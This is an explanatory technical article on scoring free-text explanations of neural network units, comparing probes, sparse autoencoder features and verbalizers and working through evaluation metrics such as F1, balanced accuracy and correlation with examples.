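# Scoring free-text explanations of neural features against probes and dictionary features

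## What is being explained, and in what vocabulary

Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, turn an input into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Engineers design the training procedure but don't choose these numbers, which come without labels. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Some of its tools produce explanations in ordinary sentences, written by a person or another language model, while others can only select from a fixed list. Either kind of explanation can be wrong, even when it is a well-written sentence, so researchers have devised many ways to score explanations against the network itself. The meaning of a score depends on which object the explanation describes and which words the tool could use.

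### The objects

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. For example, the list that a middle layer computes at the line break of a poem is one activation.

A neuron is a single slot in such a list and yields one number per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers inspecting early language networks by hand in the mid-2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of the current line.

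A direction is a weighted mix of neurons. It yields one number per token, which measures how far the activation points that way. Along one direction, for example, film reviews might run from hostile to admiring. A neuron is the special case with all the weight on one slot, and whether it deserves special attention depends on the network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one layer in an image classifier. The rotated layer carries the same information, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct visual concepts, so in that network single neurons were much better things to label than random directions. In language models, single neurons are generally thought to be less suitable. Under the superposition hypothesis, summarised by Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a model represents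 more features than an activation has slots, so features must share neurons and any one neuron responds to many unrelated things.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict one chosen label from activations. For example, a probe might predict whether a noun is singular or plural from the activation at that noun. The weights of a linear probe are a direction in activation space.

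A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), the SAE turns an activation *h* into a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds it as *ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *b* is a constant offset. Training rewards a small gap between *h* and *ĥ* and penalises non-zero coefficients. Each column is a dictionary feature, and its coefficient is the feature's value on that input. For example, an SAE used to audit a model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had a feature for chocolate in recipes.

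Neurons, directions and dictionary features each give one number per input, and "unit" is the common name for all three. The most recent tool, the verbalizer, is a language model that takes a whole activation as input, rather than individual units, and writes text about it, such as "a verse about an animal, probably building to a rhyme".

### Two tasks under one name

An explanation can describe which inputs activate a unit or how the unit affects the model's output, and the two need different evidence. A description of the first kind, such as "fires on legal citations", is a claim about every text the network could read, including texts nobody has tried. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the aim of such a description as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A good one lets a reader tell which inputs produce high activation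 and which produce low activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues call descriptions output-oriented when they predict what a feature contributes to the text the model generates.

The other job is to describe one activation on one input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and passed the activation at the line break to a verbalizer. The resulting text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which the researchers read as evidence that the model had already selected "rabbit" as the closing rhyme. The explanation can be shortened to "the model expects a rhyme with rabbit", which makes no prediction about any other poem.

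A researcher can check a description of a unit by running the network over a million tokens, recording the unit's value at each, and comparing the record with what the description implies. A description of a single activation can't be checked this way, because there is only the vector and nobody has an independent list of its contents. An SAE reading of one activation involves both kinds of description. It lists the features active at that token, but somebody wrote each feature's label by looking at many other inputs, so a mistake in a label carries over into every activation on which the feature is active.

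### Where each vocabulary closes

A probe's vocabulary is limited to the labels its maker chose. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists the need to define the property in advance as an inherent limit of the method, one that makes probes useful mainly to people who already suspect what they will find. A singular-or-plural probe will return only "singular" or "plural", even when the most interesting content of the activation is a planned rhyme.

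Network Dissection, the 2017 method of Bau and colleagues, labelled the units of image networks from a fixed list of 1,197 concepts. Annotators had marked scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours in a collection of images, and each unit was given the concept that best matched its responses. A unit that responded to something recognisable but missing from the collection scored badly, as the paper acknowledges, and *CoSy* (2024), a later framework for evaluating textual explanations of neurons, repeats the point. The collection had 584 classes of object but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and this imbalance probably affected the results. Among the units of one network that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the fifth layer, where object detectors are common, and for 37% in the first. They accepted labels that people had written freely for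 91% and 82%, so many first-layer units behaved in ways that people could describe but that the list had no words for.

Free-text labels removed that limit for individual neurons. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a procedure that searches for an English string closely associated with the image regions where a neuron is active. The resulting label can express a relation or a logical combination as well as a category.

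SAEs combine a closed set of directions with open-ended labels. The directions are fixed when training ends, and a concept without its own direction can appear only as a mixture of others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore describe SAE readings as limited to a "fixed vocabulary" with unpredictable gaps. Training does not require the directions to be interpretable, and it does not name them. Šekrst and Geld describe the usual practice, in which a person or a model looks at the inputs that most activate a direction and writes down what they share. This label can be any sentence. Either the directions or the labels can fail while the other is fine. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent, because a specialised feature can absorb a broader property. For example, an "animal" feature might stay at zero on "spaniel" because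 the "spaniel" feature already includes that property.

A verbalizer describes an activation in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, and offers this as a remedy for probes that return a single number or token. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second model that turns the description back into an activation. Šekrst and Geld describe this as ordinary English taking the place of the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom has a drawback. A verbalizer is an entire language model with its own knowledge and habits of phrase, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain. Probes and SAEs presumably have little capacity to invent content, because they apply simple, largely linear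 operations to the activation.

### Coverage, precision and faithfulness

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy case that serves well for definitions. Six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three and on nothing else. Four candidate explanations do unequally well:

| Explanation | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
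| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Coverage is the share of the photographs activating the neuron that the explanation describes. The neuron fires on three photographs, and "dog" describes two of them. On labelled data like this, coverage is usually called recall. Precision is the share of the photographs described by the explanation that activate the neuron. "Animal" describes all six photographs, and the neuron fires on only half of them. Either number alone can mislead, since "pet" has the same coverage as "animal" and the same precision as "dog".

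Neither number shows whether the network does anything with the neuron. Suppose the network writes captions, and a researcher sets the neuron to zero on the cat photograph and gets the same caption as before. "Pet" still describes perfectly when the neuron fires, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the neuron helps produce the caption. Faithfulness is the stricter requirement that an explanation be true of both the model's internal state and that state's role in producing the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the contrast as one between information that a model has encoded and information that it uses.

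The same terms apply less neatly to a single activation. Precision becomes the share of the description's claims that are true, and coverage becomes the share of the activation's contents that the description mentions. Measuring coverage requires a full inventory of those contents, so in practice researchers can only test for particular items they have reason to expect. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a verbalizer can get a high precision score with an uninformative sentence.

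### What a description can be true of

Denamganaï distinguishes three things that a claim about an activation might be true of. Much of the disagreement over verbalizers comes from switching between them.

The easiest is the input text. "The user asks about trademark compliance" is a claim that anyone holding the transcript can settle.

Under Denamganaï's definition, a network's internal activation settles a claim only if the claim holds for every run of the network that would have produced the same activation. An activation need not preserve every detail of what the model has read, so a claim can be true of the text without being settled by the activation.

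The last thing to explain is how the network computes its answer from its internal state. Šekrst and Geld recount how researchers tested a claim of this kind. Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the claim was that it does so through an intermediate representation of Texas. The researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the claim had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer. However, the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original model, although the changed answer came from the original.

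Only claims about the text can be checked directly, and much of the evidence about verbalizers consists of such checks. If a passage is about greyhounds and the verbalizer reports a text about dogs, the post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls the report "plausible". It avoids "true" because that word might suggest accuracy about the underlying computation, for which the authors have no ground truth.

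A verbalizer's answer can also be correct without showing that the studied model knows it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information "privileged" only if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. In their example, a verbalizer names the country that a person called Alice comes from. The studied model may know the country, and the verbalizer may read it off the activation. Or the activation may carry little more than the input sentence, in which case the verbalizer recovers the name "Alice" and supplies the country from its own knowledge. If the two models know the same facts, both routes give the same answer, but only the first reveals anything about the studied model beyond its input text.

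### Five errors

Two invented examples show the errors that tests of explanations need to catch. One is a unit that fires on citations of court cases from any country. The other is an activation from the last word of an email in which a tenant asks a chatbot how to recover a £900 deposit.

"Fires on legal language" is too broad for the unit, because it predicts firing on contracts and wills, where the unit does not fire. "Fires on citations of US Supreme Court cases" is too narrow, because the unit responds just as strongly to a judgment from Delhi. Huang and colleagues count the two faults separately, as Type I errors (the explanation predicts firing but the neuron does not fire) and Type II errors (the neuron fires where the explanation predicts it will not). One explanation can produce both kinds of error. For example, GPT-4 described a neuron in GPT-2 XL as responding to days of the week,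 but the neuron fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A description of the tenant's email as "a tenant trying to recover a £1,200 deposit" gets one detail wrong, and the mistake is hard to spot because everything else is right. Verbalizers make this error often enough that it has a name, confabulation. In the rabbit example, the explanations cited an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which a verbalizer describes a sentence that gives the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly says the topic is somebody's real name, but offers three different names, all wrong.

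Suppose the email opens with "Dear Ms Okafor", and a labeller who can see it writes that the activation represents a message to Ms Okafor. If the activation at the last word contains no information about the name, the description is true only of the input, but it would still pass a check against the transcript.

The remaining error is to describe the state correctly but get its effect wrong. The activation might well encode that the tenant uses British spelling, and a probe might recover this almost perfectly. But the explanation "The model relies on the spelling to decide that English law applies" would still be false if altering that part of the activation left the advice unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same distinction for sentiment: a feature may predict a text's sentiment, help a researcher steer it, or carry the model's own decision about it, and evidence for one of these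 does not establish the others.

### From a sentence to a count

A probe's mistakes are easy to count. If it returns "plural" and the held-out label is "singular", that is one error. It is harder to know what to conclude about the network from a low error rate.

Someone must turn a free-text explanation into predictions before anyone can compare it with labels. For the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues take the meaning to be the set of strings it picks out, which includes "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and infinitely many others. A test can use only a finite sample of these, together with strings outside the set, such as "pizza" and "$5.75". "Between" may or may not include its endpoints. Huang and colleagues include them, and remark that explanations "often need their own explanations". Another team could exclude them and get a different error rate for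 the same sentence and neuron.

To score a description of a single activation, Lek and colleagues have a judge (a separate language model) split it into its smallest claims and mark each one as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. By this count, between 76% and 93% of the claims from four publicly released verbalizers were contradicted or unsupported. These figures are alarming, but they measure only agreement with the source text. This method would count a true statement about the model's internal state as an error if the text did not support it, and the message to Ms Okafor as a success.

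## Choosing a measure of fit between a sentence and a feature

Once someone has labeled each text by whether it contains what the explanation describes, those labels can be compared with how strongly the unit fired on each text. Researchers have used many formulas for this comparison, and their choice can determine which of two explanations scores higher.

### Two vectors and a formula

Oikarinen and colleagues put almost all of these methods into one notation, which they call NeuronEval. Running the network over a dataset of *n* inputs, which may be whole texts, tokens or pixels, gives an activation vector *a* with one entry per input. The concept vector *c* gives the probability that the explanation's concept is present in each input. These probabilities may come from annotators, paid raters, a simulator (a model that reads the explanation and predicts the activations), or the prompts that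 produced the inputs. Every score is a function of *a* and *c* alone. Nineteen earlier methods fit this description, although they look very different.

Several of the formulas need yes-or-no values, so researchers usually count the highest few per cent of activations as firing and any concept probability of at least 0.5 as present. Each input then falls into one of four groups: the unit fires and the concept is present (TP), the unit fires without the concept (FN), the concept is present but the unit doesn't fire (FP), or neither happens (TN).

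Suppose the unit that fires on court citations from any country does so on 100 of 10,000 excerpts. The explanation "legal language" fits 400 excerpts, including 90 of those 100. The ten it misses are news stories and novels that cite a case in passing. So TP is 90, FN is 10, FP is 310 and TN is 9,590. A rival explanation, "citations of US Supreme Court cases", fits only 45 excerpts, and the unit fires on all of them.

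| Measure | Formula | "Legal language" | "US Supreme Court" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.93 | 0.725 |
| Pearson correlation | (1/*n*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*cᵢ* − *c̄*) / (*σₐσ_c*) | 0.44 | 0.67 |

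In the last formula, *ā* and *c̄* are the means of the two vectors, and *σₐ* and *σ_c* are their standard deviations. Correlation works on graded activations as well as on zeros and ones, so it doesn't require a cut-off above which the feature counts as firing.

"Legal language" scores higher on recall and balanced accuracy, and the Supreme Court explanation scores higher on the other four measures. Neither explanation is right, and people could reasonably disagree about which is worse. But the same sentence can score 0.93 or 0.22 on the same unit depending on the measure, so readers can't interpret a score without knowing the formula.

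All six measures are in use. Human studies usually measure recall, because their raters see only inputs that strongly activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues list one study that measures precision, using generated images. Network Dissection chose its labels by pixel-level IoU. Huang and colleagues use F1, which suits their reading of an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the strings it picks out. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, reports balanced accuracy for its explanations of dictionary features. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) scores explanations by the correlation between GPT-2 neurons' activations and GPT-4's predictions of them.

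F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so choosing between them is a matter of preference.

Precision and recall swap names when a researcher treats the unit as a detector of the concept instead of treating the explanation as a predictor of the unit. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, uses the detector view. Its "precision" is the share of an SAE feature's firings on which the true feature is present, which is recall in the table above. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) also uses the detector view, although the same three researchers had used the opposite convention in NeuronEval. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses neither term and instead reports "activation coverage",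 the share of a neuron's activation that falls inside the labelled region, which is also recall in the table. F1, IoU and correlation are symmetric in the two vectors, so they are the same under either convention.

### The base rate

"Legal language" scores 0.93 on balanced accuracy even though the unit doesn't fire on 310 of the 400 excerpts that contain legal language. Precision divides those 310 mistakes by the 400, whereas balanced accuracy divides them by all 9,900 excerpts on which the unit doesn't fire, which gives an error rate of only 3%. Most of those 9,900 are about cookery or football, and almost any explanation would classify them correctly.

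Accuracy, the share of excerpts on which the two columns agree, is even worse. "Legal language" scores 0.968, and an explanation that covered no excerpts would score higher, at 0.99.

AUC has the same weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen excerpt where the feature fires has a higher concept score than a randomly chosen excerpt where it doesn't, with ties counting half. When the concept labels are yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so it is also 0.93 here.

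Precision is a reliable warning only on the full dataset. Suppose a tester reduces the labelling work by using all 100 firing excerpts and only 100 random non-firing ones. About three of the non-firing excerpts will contain legal language, so precision will appear to be 90/93, or 0.97. F1 rises from 0.36 to 0.93 and correlation from 0.44 to 0.87, though the unit and the explanation haven't changed.

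Small samples make this worse. EleutherAI scores an explanation on 50 firing excerpts and 20 random non-firing ones. For "legal language", more than half of such samples would contain no excerpt that exposes the mistake. EleutherAI acknowledges that randomly sampled counterexamples are a weak signal for precision.

### Damaging a correct explanation

To find which formulas have this kind of weakness, Oikarinen and colleagues take a unit and a concept vector that describes it well, damage the vector, and check whether the score falls. The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by changing each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with probability one half. The extra-labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad by changing randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles.

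They rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count a drop in score only if it exceeds 0.001. A metric passes if its score drops for more than 90% of units in both tests. The real units come from eight settings, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, linear probes for the features of birds, and the output units of two GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. They also simulate ideal units that match their concept exactly, with firing rates from about one in two inputs to one in 10,000.

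The first two columns of numbers below show the results of the tests on the court-citation unit, starting from the correct explanation, which scores 1 on every measure. The last two show the share of real units on which Oikarinen and colleagues found that the score fell.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Real units, missing labels | Real units, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
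| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.995 | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.995 | 95% | 59% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 0.51 | 0.50 | 96% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99% | 100% |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which a tester traces by lowering the threshold at which a concept score counts as "present". Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors. Of the 18 metrics, only AUPRC, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and correlation pass.

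In the missing-labels test, precision falls for about half of real units (46%). Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so the result depends on which labels are deleted. Three other metrics also fail this test: mean activation difference (a unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it), and versions of AUC and balanced accuracy that swap the roles of unit and concept. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, fails both tests because it depends largely on the order of thousands of irrelevant inputs. Two further metrics gave mixed results.

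### Rare firing

Most of the failures happen because the units fire rarely. For an ideal unit that fires on a fraction *γ* of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labelled positive lowers F1 by a third, whatever *γ* is, but lowers balanced accuracy by only *γ* / 2(1 − *γ*). That is 0.056 for a unit that fires on a tenth of inputs, 0.005 for the court-citation unit, and 0.00005 for a unit that fires once in 10,000 inputs. SAE training pushes dictionary features to fire rarely, so balanced accuracy is least sensitive to an explanation's breadth on the features that researchers most want to label.

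The results for real units fit this account. In the two bird settings, where every concept appears in at least 5% of the pictures, balanced accuracy fell for every unit in both tests. Among the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where a typical class covers 0.1% of the pictures, balanced accuracy fell for only 24% of units in the extra-labels test.

Balanced accuracy does fall, but by less than the threshold. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.001 to 0.0001 on the same ImageNet neurons, the 24% rose to almost 100%. With perfect labels for the entire dataset, balanced accuracy would rank the correct explanation above the broad one. But nobody has such labels for free-text concepts, and a difference of 0.005 would disappear in the noise of any sample we could afford to label.

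Adding labels at random may not reflect how real explanations go wrong. "Legal language" adds contracts and wills to the citations, not an arbitrary hundred excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this by replacing each ImageNet class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical. The same metrics do pass, but balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units with the real categories and for none with the random labels. This is probably because many of the broader categories more than double the number of labels, which makes the error easier to detect. The random version may therefore be somewhat harsher than practice, although 65% is still a failure.

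### Top-and-random samples

Correlation passes both tests on the full dataset, but many published correlations come from a different sample. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues departed from random text because neurons fire so seldom that a random sample contains few activations to predict. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A uniform sample would probably contain neither, so the explanation would go untested. The common solution is top-and-random sampling, in which half the sample is the inputs that activate the unit most and half is random.

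With this sample, correlation fails the extra-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, and the score fell for only 60% of real units. This happens because the random draw often misses the extra labels. For the court-citation unit, doubling the labels adds 100 false ones among 9,900 silent excerpts, or about 1%. A random draw of 25 excerpts misses all of them 78% of the time, which leaves the score unchanged. In the simulations at this firing rate, the score failed to fall in 77% of runs. Half the sample is made up of inputs on which the unit fires, so the correlation behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly.

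Top-and-random sampling can also inflate the scores of units that stay active through whole passages. The 2023 post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compared directions from an early form of SAE with individual neurons in a small language model, using five top fragments and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. In the residual stream, the learned directions scored no higher than the neurons on all ten fragments combined, but they scored higher on the top fragments alone and on the random fragments alone. Some neurons stayed active through a whole passage of numbers, so an explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" could raise the combined correlation by separating the top fragments from the random ones, without predicting which tokens within a fragment would have high activations.

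Oversampling does not bias the estimate if the tester corrects for it. In the balanced sample of 200 excerpts, each non-firing excerpt stands for 99 in the dataset. Counting the three that contain legal language 99 times each gives 297 mistakes, and precision returns to 0.23. The correction also makes the estimate noisier. If the sample had happened to include one such excerpt instead of three, the estimate would have been 0.48. Sampling more of the inputs that are likely to contain the concept can reduce this noise. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, do this for image neurons. They use an image-and-text model that takes little compute to estimate where the concept is present, and they sample more often the pictures for which both that estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average. They then weight each picture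 to correct for the uneven sampling. They needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to estimate the full-dataset correlation equally well.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) keeps a form of AUC but makes the comparison harder. For each feature, it finds neighbours, which are other features that fire on nearly the same texts. A judge reads the explanation and two texts, one on which only the original feature fires and one on which only a neighbour fires, and must give the first text a higher probability of activating the original feature. The explanation "legal language" would score badly against a neighbour that fires on contracts. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the procedure takes roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score.

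### Units whose function is known

The two damage tests show whether a score moves in the right direction. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether the score picks out the right explanation from a list. They used the output neurons of an image classifier, whose functions are known because each was trained to detect a particular class, such as "lizard" or "teapot". They scored every pairing of neuron and candidate explanation, then measured whether the correct pairings ranked highest. A result of 1 means every correct pairing outscored every wrong one, and guessing gives a result near 0.

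Averaged over ten settings in vision and language, correlation did best:

| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 |

F1's lead over precision and balanced accuracy is too small to rule them out on its own. But the averages hide a much larger effect of the choice of candidates. When the ImageNet candidates were 1,000 separate classes, recall scored 0.999, because no wrong candidate was a broader version of the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, along with units for them. Recall fell to 0.08 and top-and-random correlation fell from 0.999 to 0.44, while ordinary correlation fell only from nearly 1 to 0.94. A weak metric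 can therefore score very well if none of the candidates is too broad. With free-text explanations, there is no such limit on the candidates, since a language model can always write something as broad as "legal language".

Correlation does better than F1, probably because it doesn't need a cut-off. F1 needs one to define when a unit is firing, which discards the difference between weak and strong activations, and no single cut-off suits every unit. The ranking may not carry over to hidden units. Most of the units in this test are output neurons or trained concept detectors, because their correct answers are known, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that these units may differ systematically from the rest.

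### Inputs written to fit the explanation

Some methods avoid labelling by having a generative model produce inputs from the explanation and checking whether the unit fires on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write one set of texts that should activate the feature and another that should not. It takes the feature's highest activation on any token in each text, averages these values within each set, and uses the difference between the two averages as the score. The paper presents a large difference as a sign that the explanation is specific and not a vague summary of a topic.

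Such a score penalises explanations that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow. Texts written to fit "legal language" would include many contracts, which would not activate the citation unit. Texts written to fit "citations of US Supreme Court cases" would activate it every time, so that explanation would get the highest score even though it misses 55 of the 100 excerpts that activate the unit. The score would not reflect these misses because the generated texts would not include excerpts of the kind the explanation leaves out, such as judgments from Delhi.

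Adding ordinary text as a comparison doesn't solve this. The usual procedure labels every generated input 1 and every item in an existing dataset 0, even items that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the concept vector is then missing labels from the start, much like the vectors in their first test. Researchers who use this procedure, as *CoSy* does, tend to choose metrics that missing labels barely affect. That is sensible given their data, but such metrics cannot penalise an explanation for being too narrow.

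The measured fit also depends on which test sentences the generator tends to write. For example, EleutherAI notes that if a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a model writing test sentences might produce only the "don't" cases.

The remedy is to add a measurement on real data. Huang and colleagues estimate precision from generated strings and recall from existing text, then combine the two into an F1 score. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which labels neurons in image models, reports each neuron's activation on generated images alongside a correlation on real ones.

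### Limits of the measures that pass

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary conditions. Cosine similarity, one of the five metrics that passed, shows why passing is not sufficient. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of bird-concept neurons changes nothing important, since the next layer can absorb the constant, but it cut cosine similarity's result in the known-function test from 0.90 to 0.04. It left all the other metrics' results unchanged. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average, so the added constant does not affect it, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend it instead.

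F1 depends on how often a feature fires, so its values aren't comparable across features. The explanation "legal language" covers 90% of the firing excerpts and 3.1% of the silent ones. With that coverage, its F1 is 0.36 if the feature fires on 1% of excerpts, 0.83 if it fires on 10%, and 0.05 if it fires on 0.1%. F1 can therefore rank several explanations of the same feature, but an average over a dictionary partly reflects how often its features fire.

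Sampling error also varies between metrics. Yan and colleagues derive bounds of the form √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*m*), where *δ* is the accepted risk of error and *m* is the number of inputs in the metric's denominator. For "legal language", the worst-case error at 95% confidence is 0.014 for accuracy, which uses all 10,000 excerpts, 0.07 for precision, which uses 400, and 0.14 for recall, which uses 100. Accuracy converged fastest in their simulations, but this is a poor reason to choose it, because accuracy provides little information about the explanation.

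Wrong labels do more damage when the concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters. At that rate, raters labeling all 10,000 excerpts would correctly mark about 350 as legal language and wrongly mark about 1,250 others. Scores from any of the five passing metrics would then mostly reflect noise in the labels.

Every score depends on the dataset used to compute the two vectors. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", an automatic labeller will probably write just "Tom", and validation on the same data will give that label a perfect score. Changing the formula would not help, because "Tom" and "Tom after Hello" give the same predictions on every excerpt in the data.

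## Predicting activations from the explanation: simulation, detection and fuzzing

Every formula for comparing an explanation with a unit requires knowing where the explained concept is present. People can't read thousands of excerpts for each of a model's units, so since 2023 researchers have mostly used language models instead. The language model reads the explanation and predicts where the unit will fire, and the researcher compares these predictions with the unit's recorded activations. The tests differ mainly in how detailed the predictions must be.

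### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI in May 2023. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and picked the five on which a given neuron reached its highest values. GPT-4 read those five, with the neuron's value beside each token, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, reading the explanation and some new excerpts without the neuron's values and predicting a value from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true values, with the tokens of all the test excerpts pooled.

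For each token, the simulator gives a probability to each of the eleven possible answers, and the prediction is the mean of the answers weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 0.5 to "7" and 0.5 to "9", the prediction is 8.

Suppose the test text is "The tenant cited Street v Mountford", split into six tokens, and the unit is the invented one that fires on court citations. The table shows the unit's true activations and those a simulator might predict from two explanations.

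| Token | True value | From "citations of court cases" | From "legal language" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tenant | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| cited | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Street | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| v | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Mountford | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The true values have a mean of 4, and subtracting it leaves −4, −4, −4, 2, 6 and 4. The predictions from "citations of court cases" also have a mean of 4, which leaves −4, −4, −2, 4, 4 and 2. Multiplying the two lists token by token and adding the products gives 16 + 16 + 8 + 8 + 24 + 8 = 80. The squares of the first list add up to 104 and those of the second to 72, so the score is 80 / √(104 × 72), or 0.92. The same steps for "legal language" give 24 / √(104 × 30), or 0.43.

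The first explanation is correct but scores below 1 because the simulator predicted some activity on "cited" and put the highest value on the wrong part of the citation. A low score can therefore come from simulator errors. The score also doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right overall strength. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

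Bills and colleagues at OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The average score was about 0.15, and just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, reached 0.8. The low average could mean that the explanations were bad, that GPT-4 was a bad simulator, or that most neurons have no short explanation. Some evidence supports the third possibility. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in one layer and 0.718 for directions in the same layer that the OpenAI team had optimised to be easy to explain. The 0.718 is inflated because the optimisation targeted the score itself, but it does show that the procedure can return high scores for suitable units.

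### Fine-tuned simulators and explainers

Simulating activations with a large model and a long prompt takes a lot of compute. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to output the 0–10 value at each token directly. This reduced the compute enough for them to use simulation to choose between explanations as well as to grade them. For each neuron, a fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates from strongly activating excerpts, and the researchers kept the one with the highest simulation score.

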